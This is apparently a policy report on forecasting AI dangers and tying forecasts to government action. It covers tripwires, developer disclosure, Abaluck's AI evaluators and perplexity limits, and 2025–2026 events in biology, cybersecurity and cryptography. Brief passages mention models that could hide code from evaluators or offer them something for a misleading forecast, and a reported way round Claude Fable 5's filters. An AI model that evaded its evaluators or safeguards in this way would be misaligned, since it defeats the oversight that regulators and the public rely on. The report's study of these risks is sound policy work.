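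Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but there is neither a set of similar events nor an exact model for AI risk. They prefer *resilience*, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

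Defending against biological attacks means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Defending against cyberattacks means helping schools, hospitals and power companies find and fix their weaknesses. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI, and whether the dangerous capability arrives next year or in ten years. They also still work if someone steals or copies a model, whereas limits on access to a model fail once it leaks.

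In their May 2026 follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restricting access to advanced AI delays the wide availability of similar abilities by a few months at most. They accept that a short delay can help defenders prepare. In the lognormal example, keeping an ability from the public for six more months would cut the chance that an 18-month response is late from 34% to 16%, and three more months would cut it to 25%. A restriction therefore helps most when a country is also building resilience.

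Resilience also takes time to build. A president can restrict a company by order, but protecting thousands of hospitals requires money from a legislature and cooperation from many agencies and owners. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government is bad at this work and has neglected it. They propose improving ordinary policymaking, which is sensible but probably slow, so a government that chose this approach would need to start well before the danger became obvious.

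### Limited budgets still require a ranking

General readiness would be enough if a government could afford to prepare for everything. *Capability-Based Planning* predicts that any broad set of scenarios will produce a list of capabilities far beyond realistic budgets. Winter and Bullock recommend spending much more, but the American centre's $15 million suggests that governments won't do so soon. More money also wouldn't produce experts immediately. Even measures that Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome, such as screening DNA orders and defending hospitals' computers, compete for the same people, so somebody has to choose between them.

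Suppose a small team can build one safeguard at a time, and each takes 12 months. Forecasters' median estimates are 12 months until a dangerous cyber ability and 36 months until a biological one, both with the same relative uncertainty as before.

| Order of work | Chance that the cyber safeguard is late | Chance that the biological safeguard is late |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber first | 50% | 28% |
| Biology first | 84% | 6% |

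If being late would do equal harm in both cases, the team should start with cyber. It should start with biology if being late there would do more than about 1.5 times as much harm. An epidemic could easily be that much worse than a wave of cyberattacks, so it may still be right to start with biology even though that danger arrives later.

Even a forecast too rough to fix a date can settle which safeguard a team should build first. If the median for the cyber ability moved from 12 months to 18, the break-even figure would rise only from 1.5 to 1.7. An official who believed that an epidemic would be ten times as costly would choose the same order either way. Officials can spend any remaining money on the staff and legal powers that every response needs.

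## How can a forecast be made to trigger action?

Even after a ministry has chosen which safeguard to build first, officials can keep putting off the work to wait for a better forecast. A *tripwire*, which is an observation agreed in advance that sets off a required action, removes some of that freedom to delay. The main proposals differ in which observation they use.

| What sets off the action | Who decides that it has happened | Most likely failure |
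|---|---|---|
| A model passes a test for a dangerous ability | Usually the developer | The ability arrives before anyone has built the safeguard |
| A developer forecasts or reports a dangerous ability | The developer, then a government office | The developer gives too late a date or stays silent |
| The forecast probability of a disaster passes a limit | A regulator using AI forecasters | False alarms, or developers hiding information |
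| A general measure of model strength passes a limit | Developers, by agreement | Nobody knows which danger to prepare for |

### Waiting until a model has the ability

Under an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes six capabilities that should count:

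- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective, for example in votes changed per dollar
- greatly strengthening a moderately resourced state's cyber operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown software flaws
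- automating AI research or greatly speeding it up

Karnofsky listed only capabilities with a credible route to enormous damage, meaning some real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The damage also had to be likely even after people reacted. Fraud might fail this test, because early cases could lead banks to improve their defences before losses grew very large. Karnofsky also looked for dangers that are hard to guard against. If a cheap, quick measure would remove most of a risk, developers should adopt it as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible, without waiting for a tripwire.

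People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky points out that companies worded their first thresholds loosely and didn't explain how they had chosen them. One OpenAI threshold referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" for people with basic training, and Epoch AI later had to judge for itself whether GPT-5.2 met it.

Karnofsky's remedy is to pair each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. For the first capability on the list, the test might require the AI model to coach an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be less dangerous in the real world than its result suggests, but nobody would have a practical way to find out, so the developer should arguably assume that it is dangerous. Evaluators could then design cheaper tests that any model able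 to pass the limit eval would also pass. Active Site's trial with novices came fairly close to a limit eval, but such trials are slow, and a developer that relied on them alone would often get its answer after releasing the next model.

Since a test can only detect an ability that a model already has, the trigger has to be set below the dangerous level. The distance between them is the *safety margin*. If an ability doubles every d months, testers check every t months and the safeguard takes R months to build, the margin has to cover

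(t + R) / d doublings.

With tests every six months, the trigger would have to be at these fractions of the dangerous level:

| Time to build the safeguard | Ability doubles every 8 months | Ability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| None, because it is ready | 1/1.7 | 1/2.8 |
| 6 months | 1/2.8 | 1/8 |
| 24 months | 1/13 | 1/181 |

Going by the bottom right figure, the health official's two-year rule means acting on a model 30 months behind the dangerous one, and that earlier model might show no recognisable sign of the ability. If-then commitments still depend on a forecast, because nobody can choose a margin without estimating d. If better tools might later double what a finished model can do, the developer has to halve the trigger level.

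The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares eight large developers. As of November 2025, it lists frameworks of this general kind for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Companies write these commitments themselves and can change them. OpenAI's April 2025 version, like Anthropic's current policy, also takes account of rivals. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

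### Making developers forecast and report

The European Union comes closest to requiring a forecast. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security divide each severe risk into tiers, normally defined by measurable capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. Companies must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties, and outline which safeguards each tier would require.

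The code also calls for a safety margin that allows for improvements made after testing, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. A company may also need to consider how accurate similar assessments have been. A company that has repeatedly predicted too late a date should leave a larger margin.

CSET, the Georgetown centre where Toner works, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. But an estimate that the next tier is six months away doesn't oblige anyone to act in that time. The developer also sets its own level of acceptable risk. According to the summary of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the developer uses that level to decide whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford University, recommends something closer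 to a trigger. Before pretraining, developers would estimate what a system will be able to do and use the estimate to place it in a risk tier. They would repeat this at set points until after release, and each tier would have its own safeguards at every point.

METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for a fictional developer, with a section for the estimated dates. A later version (METR, 2025) marks which clauses come from the European code and which from California's SB 53.

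California's law does not require such dates. Large developers must publish their thresholds for identifying catastrophic risks and the safeguards they apply. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries might reveal a precursor in a model that outsiders have never seen. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

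After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which gave the state an argument for going further. The report counts prediction and modelling as good evidence for policy, along with harm that has already happened. It also calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advises lawmakers to provide for changing a threshold's value and for replacing the underlying measure when it stops working.

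A developer that must forecast its own progress has an obvious reason to give a late date, since an early one invites scrutiny. A regulator could score the forecasts afterwards and fine companies for inaccuracy, but the fine would have to be large. Suppose a company privately believes it has a probability p of reaching the next tier within a year. Let B be what it would gain by moving its stated forecast from 100% to zero, with smaller changes worth proportionally less, and let the fine be K times the forecast's Brier score. The company does best by stating

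p − B/(2K).

If p is 40%, B is $60 million and K is $100 million, the company will report 10%. To limit the understatement to five percentage points, the regulator would have to raise K to $600 million. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The company can also avoid a bad score by never running the test that would show it had reached the tier, so someone outside the company should decide when it has.

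The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes that developers report abilities they have found instead of forecasting them. Its *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) adapts a practice from computer security, in which people who discover a software flaw tell those who can fix it before telling the public. A "finder", such as a developer or an independent researcher, reports a dangerous ability to a government coordinator, who sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", the people at agencies and companies who can act on them, such as the health official.

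In one of IAPS's hypothetical scenarios, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the company and the government use that ability to strengthen critical infrastructure. In another, improvements to a public biological design tool make it substantially more useful for designing pathogens, and reports let the government track this progress and gradually develop countermeasures. Ongoing reports would help the official more than a single alarm, because she could begin work on her rule at the first sign of progress.

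The experts IAPS interviewed repeatedly complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. When reporting duties are vague, companies that fear punishment for silence may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while companies unsure whether the law protects them may report too little. Reports can also stall with the coordinator because no agency is clearly responsible for newer dangers such as deceptive models. IAPS therefore wants the president or Congress to name a lead agency for each group of defenders.

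*An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee) suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls in the US Commerce Department, should be the coordinator, and that Congress should make reporting compulsory. In May 2026 the department made narrower arrangements. Its AI centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The companies may supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, which makes the tests more informative, but an agreement to test a model does not settle who must act on a bad result.

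### Acting on a probability

Abaluck would start the response before any test shows the dangerous ability. The proposal works like this:

1. A government agency or its contractor builds several AI forecasters, called evaluators, from different companies' models.
2. Every leading laboratory gives the evaluators read-only access to its code, training runs and research notes.
3. Each evaluator separately forecasts specified disasters 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, assuming that the laboratory carries on with its current plans.
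4. A rule fixed in advance combines the forecasts into one headline figure, perhaps the highest of them.
5. If that figure passes a limit, the laboratories pause development of their most advanced models while people carry out an extensive audit.
6. Work resumes once the forecast probability of disaster *if it resumes* has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

A forecast that can stop an industry has to be as precise as a contract, because companies will look for gaps in it. Abaluck's five requirements for a question, introduced earlier with the GPT-7 example, therefore matter more here.

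| Part of the question | Abaluck's example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives general access to GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | Forecasters assume different safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people | People argue about whether a small outbreak counts |
| Deadline | June 2029 | A forecast can never turn out wrong |
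| Place | Anywhere in the world | A company excludes deaths abroad |
| Role of the model | Access to GPT-7 was necessary or a substantial factor | Any attacker who once used a chatbot counts |

The forecast assumes that certain safeguards are missing, including identity checks on people who ask high-risk biology questions, which the health official wants to require. If her rule came into force, the evaluators would have to forecast the risk with those checks in place, and the result might be low enough to end a pause. For a smaller disaster, safeguards lowered the median risk estimate of the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity experts from 1.25% to 0.4%. With a limit of 1%, the first figure would start a pause and the second would end it. However, if nobody built the safeguards during the pause, the forecast might never fall.

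Abaluck leaves open where the limit should be, beyond saying that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would demand immediate action. A cost-benefit test can give a starting point. If a measure costs C and removes a share r of a risk whose harm would be H, it is worth taking when the probability of that harm is above

C / (r × H).

Righetti equated 12,000 deaths with $100 billion. At that rate, a million deaths would cost about $8.3 trillion. The costs below are invented, and each measure is assumed to halve the risk.

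| Measure | Cost | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for a year | $1 billion | 0.02% |
| Holding back one model for three months | $8 billion | 0.2% |
| Pausing all advanced development for three months | $40 billion | 1% |

A single limit would therefore be a mistake. The official could justify identity checks at one-fortieth of the probability needed to justify a general pause. Having several limits also makes errors less harmful, since a false alarm at the lowest level leads only to some paperwork. The share r is hard to estimate, though, and Abaluck acknowledges that the forecasts show that some action is needed but not which action would work.

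The forecasts also don't extend far enough ahead for slow safeguards. Abaluck's longest horizon is 12 months, which is long enough to order a pause but a year too short for the official's two-year rule. She would need an extra forecast at 24 or 36 months, which she would use only to start preparations. It would probably be less accurate.

Before any of this carries legal force, Abaluck wants evaluators to show in two stages that they can forecast better than superforecasters or prediction markets. They would first use their inside information to forecast nearer events, such as model release dates and company valuations. They would then have to give accurate probabilities for events closer to a disaster. These could include biosecurity failures short of disaster, an AI system's success at persuading people to exercise or buy a product, and how well one AI system can improve the training of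 another. On the last of these, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made a small neural network train about 52 times as fast, compared with four times for a skilled human. Evaluators could try to predict the result for larger networks.

False alarms could still reduce trust in the system, and ministers may not tolerate many mistakes that each cost billions. The risk is greater if the headline figure is the highest of many forecasts. Suppose the evaluators track six dangers, and the forecast for each has a 5% chance of wrongly exceeding its limit in any quarter. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pause is 26% in a quarter and 71% in a year. Requiring the forecast to stay above the limit for several weeks, or two evaluators to agree, would reduce that chance but also delay justified pauses.

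A justified pause can also look like a false alarm, because it may prevent the disaster. Abaluck's conditional wording partly solves this. A 3% forecast is conditional on work continuing, so if the work stops, the absence of a disaster is not evidence against the forecast. But this also means that nobody can ever check the forecasts that caused pauses. The regulator learns only how accurate the forecasts below the limit were, and a few years without a disaster are weak evidence even about those. Abaluck's validation events occur often enough to provide a record, though skill at predicting release dates is only modest evidence of skill at predicting epidemics.

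Laboratories might hide information to keep the forecast low. Abaluck proposes audits of the records that evaluators receive, and penalties for deliberate concealment, up to criminal charges and the loss of permission to train models. Large penalties are more realistic for concealment than for a wrong forecast, because investigators can find a deleted file but can seldom prove that a company misstated its beliefs.

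The models might also hide code from the evaluators, or offer them something in return for a misleading forecast. Abaluck would use evaluators of different origins and not tell the laboratories which ones, but doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from evading them. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run on secure computers and release only probabilities, with their explanations sealed for the regulator. But a minister would then have to ask parliament and the public to accept a very expensive pause without letting them read the reasons for it.

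### Acting on one general number

OpenAI's proposal does not involve forecasting particular disasters. Pachocki wants developers to share a measure based on *perplexity*, another way of expressing pretraining loss. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text equals that of a choice between two equally likely options. OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of perplexity, which in this example is about 0.7.

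Under one proposal, developers would agree not to pass a numerical limit on AI capability until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example through a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. They argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

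Like other general measures, perplexity covers dangers that nobody has thought to test for, but it gives little specific warning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7 but says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". If the health official learned that a model had entered that range, she would not know whether to check the identity of biology users, warn hospitals about cyberattacks or do neither. She would also have little time to find out. At the pace that Cotra and Denain calculated for OpenAI's models since February 2026, log-perplexity falls by 0.02, the width of that range, in less than seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the earlier pace.

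Companies would also have to agree on how to calculate the number. A model processes text in pieces called *tokens*, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,050. If one divides the passage into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,000, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.53, and the second looks much closer to any limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this problem, but the companies would still need to test on the same text, which none of the models could have seen in training. Mowshowitz thinks comparisons between companies can wait, since it is most useful at first to see how each company's own models change over time.

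Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 sets out in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it could stop the wrong model. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and would have reached a limit first, although it scored 12 points less on Anthropic's index of general capability. Companies tempted to give a low forecast would also be tempted to change their training so that the loss looks worse, which they could do at almost no cost and without weakening the model.

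Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement-learning environments contributed to recent incidents. Lorica warns that laboratories could also use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods. Progress might then jump when the pause ended, leaving the official with less warning than before.

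Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two correspond to recognisable dangers, so they give more specific warning than loss does, but they still give no warning about viruses. Outsiders can't measure them without access to the laboratories. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of AI research that AI performs. They would in effect be human versions of Abaluck's evaluators, although Anthropic would be admitting them by choice.

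Such an arrangement can leave out important evidence, as an earlier exercise shows. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published version. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. While that may be a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, it is a poor reason to keep it from a regulator, who may have to defend a pause in court.

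## What happened when warnings were given in biology, cyber security and cryptography?

Most of the triggers above are still proposals, but AI developers have already given public warnings about biology and cybersecurity. The dates show how much time each warning allowed and who used it. In cryptography, the science of codes and digital signatures, AI systems by contrast became dangerous in 2026 with little public warning.

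The earliest warnings left enough time for new laws. On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Anthropic soon gave a similar estimate for cyberattacks, and in October 2024 it urged governments to act within 18 months. That period ended in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans.

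### Biology

Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their biological safeguards around the start of the period Amodei had named. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged that the model did not need stronger protection but that its successors might. It therefore began putting a stricter standard in place "in anticipation of near future model releases" (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Three months later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard, announcing it on 22 May (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025).

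The new safeguards included filters that scan questions and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, giving the company that long to notice.

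Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections. It explained that acting early let it test and refine them before it depended on them.

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach its "high" level in biology, at which they could meaningfully help people with basic training to create a biological threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) followed 29 days later, on 17 July. The agent, which can browse the web and run programs for a user, was the first product OpenAI classified as high, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice that much help, but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

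July 2025 is therefore when OpenAI began to assume that the ability had arrived, though nobody had demonstrated it. The assumption may have been premature, given how little the leading models helped beginners in the Active Site trial that summer.

The June notice was closer to an advance announcement than to a forecast. OpenAI runs biology tests on its models during training, so it probably had partial results for the systems it described. It had already said in February 2025, in the system card for its deep research tool, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Counting from then, outsiders had nearly five months' warning.

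OpenAI, which gave the warning, was also best placed to use it. It had already put early versions of its planned safeguards into weaker models such as o3, where it could correct mistakes at lower risk. The health official couldn't have done much with 29 days' notice, or even five months', because her identity-checking rule takes two years. She would have had to start in 2023, based on Amodei's testimony, when models were much weaker and it was far from clear what a rule should require.

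Filters inside a model also do nothing to strengthen other defences, such as the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI called for stronger screening in its notice, but the American screening rule had gone back for revision in May. The United States therefore had no settled rule in the months when two of its leading developers decided they could no longer rule out the danger. Britain had published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. From August 2025 the EU's AI Act required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, including biological ones, although the European Commission could not impose penalties for another year.

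The warnings came entirely from tests and expert judgement, with no small AI-assisted epidemic beforehand. They persuaded companies to act, but not the officials responsible for DNA screening. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) set out another plan to strengthen biological defences, and described AI's abilities in biology as improving rapidly and becoming more widely available.

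### Cybersecurity

OpenAI's main warning about cyberattacks came on 10 December 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and warned that its upcoming models would probably pose a "high" risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "high" for cybersecurity.

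Limited harm had already occurred. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers, whom it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to carry out most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anyone waiting for a small problem before acting could have acted then, nearly five months before the much stronger model appeared.

That model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Three examples give an idea of its skill:

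- In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
- In FFmpeg, a video program built into many others, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- In the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

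Anthropic reported these flaws to the software's maintainers, who fixed them. It kept the model off general sale and gave access to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

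The restricted release substituted for a safeguard that did not yet exist. Anthropic had biological filters ready for Opus 4 before it knew the model needed them, but in April 2026 it still had to make progress on filters for cyberattacks before it could offer a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. Withholding the model gave Anthropic time to work on those filters and gave defenders time to secure software. However, Anthropic expected that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months.

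OpenAI's December warning may have had little to do with this decision. Anthropic was responding to what its own finished model could do, and its staff would have seen those results even without OpenAI's forecast. Anthropic had also been discussing the model with US officials, so they learned something about it before the public did.

### What the US government did in June 2026

The federal response came on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, when President Trump signed an executive order. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead. The new order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening their defences.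 They must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, and set up a clearinghouse where government and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

The order gives officials another 30 days to design something close to a tripwire. A classified test measures a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which results make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

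The test covers only cyberattacks, so the order would not cover a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking, and would give the health official no warning.

Ten days later the government used an existing compulsory power. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that particular exports need a licence. The letter covered the company's Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the step unprecedented.

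Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the version with strong filters that it had released to the public. The method amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this view. Outsiders could not check its account against the government's, because the directive was still unpublished when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared.

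The letter applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off both models for every user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company did this because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Working identity checks, which the health official wants for biology, would have allowed a much narrower response.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the fix was one additional filter, aimed at a technique Amazon researchers had found, and that the government's AI centre reviewed the safeguards first. The government could stop a model within hours, but it took 18 days to settle on a small fix. Officials might have needed less time if they had agreed beforehand what would justify a suspension and what would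 end it.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the two episodes as proof that the order had created an involuntary approval system in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of American politics.

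Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, almost exactly on schedule, but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, reports that in October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, bodies such as Britain's AISI could lose their early access, and officials outside the United States would learn of a dangerous ability only after an American release. The secrecy also makes forecasting hard, because outsiders cannot write a checkable question about when the framework will apply.

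### Amodei's account of the delay

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei tried to explain why years of warning had produced so little. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He judged that governments' first serious steps were at least a year behind the technology.

In his essay, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law written then could have imposed useless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic had already found that requirements that mattered little could take up nearly all the effort spent on its own safety policy. It therefore backed laws requiring developers to publish their safety procedures and report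 incidents, hoping that the evidence would support more precise laws later.

Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. Under his proposal, independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed. He compares this to American aircraft certification, and warns that biological risks may soon follow the cyber ones.

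If Congress starts work on a law only once a danger is clear, the law will arrive late, however well it is drafted. The essay only partly addresses this problem. Amodei wants governments to lay foundations that would let them respond faster to later dangers, which would help, but he also advises them not to act too early. A standing power to require safeguards would avoid some of the delay, but the events of June suggest that it needs conditions. Anthropic supported giving the government authority to block unsafe models, and then objected that the government had blocked Anthropic's own models without a fair or transparent process.

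### Cryptography

A digital signature is secure only while nobody can solve the mathematical problem behind it in a practical amount of time. HAWK was a signature method meant to resist attack by quantum computers, and its designers had proposed it as a US standard. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

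Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

The discovery harmed nobody, because nobody had deployed HAWK. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the competition for these standards, publishes the candidates and invites researchers to attack them for years before it chooses. In 2022, researchers broke two earlier candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, on ordinary computers without help from AI. A small problem came first in this case because NIST's process is designed to expose flaws before deployment.

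Nobody seems to have warned specifically that AI was about to gain this skill. OpenAI's notices concerned biology and cyberattacks, and Amodei's essay, published weeks before the HAWK result, does not mention codebreaking. Mythos Preview, the model that broke HAWK, had existed since at least 7 April, 112 days before Anthropic published the attack. The researcher's guidance may have been essential, so the model might not have been able to break HAWK alone in April. Still, the case fits the earlier point that testers cannot detect an ability they have not thought to look for.

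In November Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in an older system, RSA with 1024-bit keys (Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, 2026). RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number, about 309 digits long for a 1024-bit key, into its prime factors. AI agents guided by experts found both weaknesses within weeks. One gets past older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk.

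The public had some warning here because researchers track progress by factoring increasingly large numbers from a published list. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026, PostQuantum.com reported that an 896-bit number had been factored with Claude's help, 16 days after the 862-bit RSA-260 was factored.

More important, NIST had told federal agencies in 2011 to stop creating signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys after 2013. NIST did this because ordinary computers were getting faster, so it didn't need to foresee AI. Systems that followed the advice had been using longer keys for more than a decade when the weaknesses were found, and those that ignored it were vulnerable.

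Some findings remain secret. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses that they said posed no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, announced no pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

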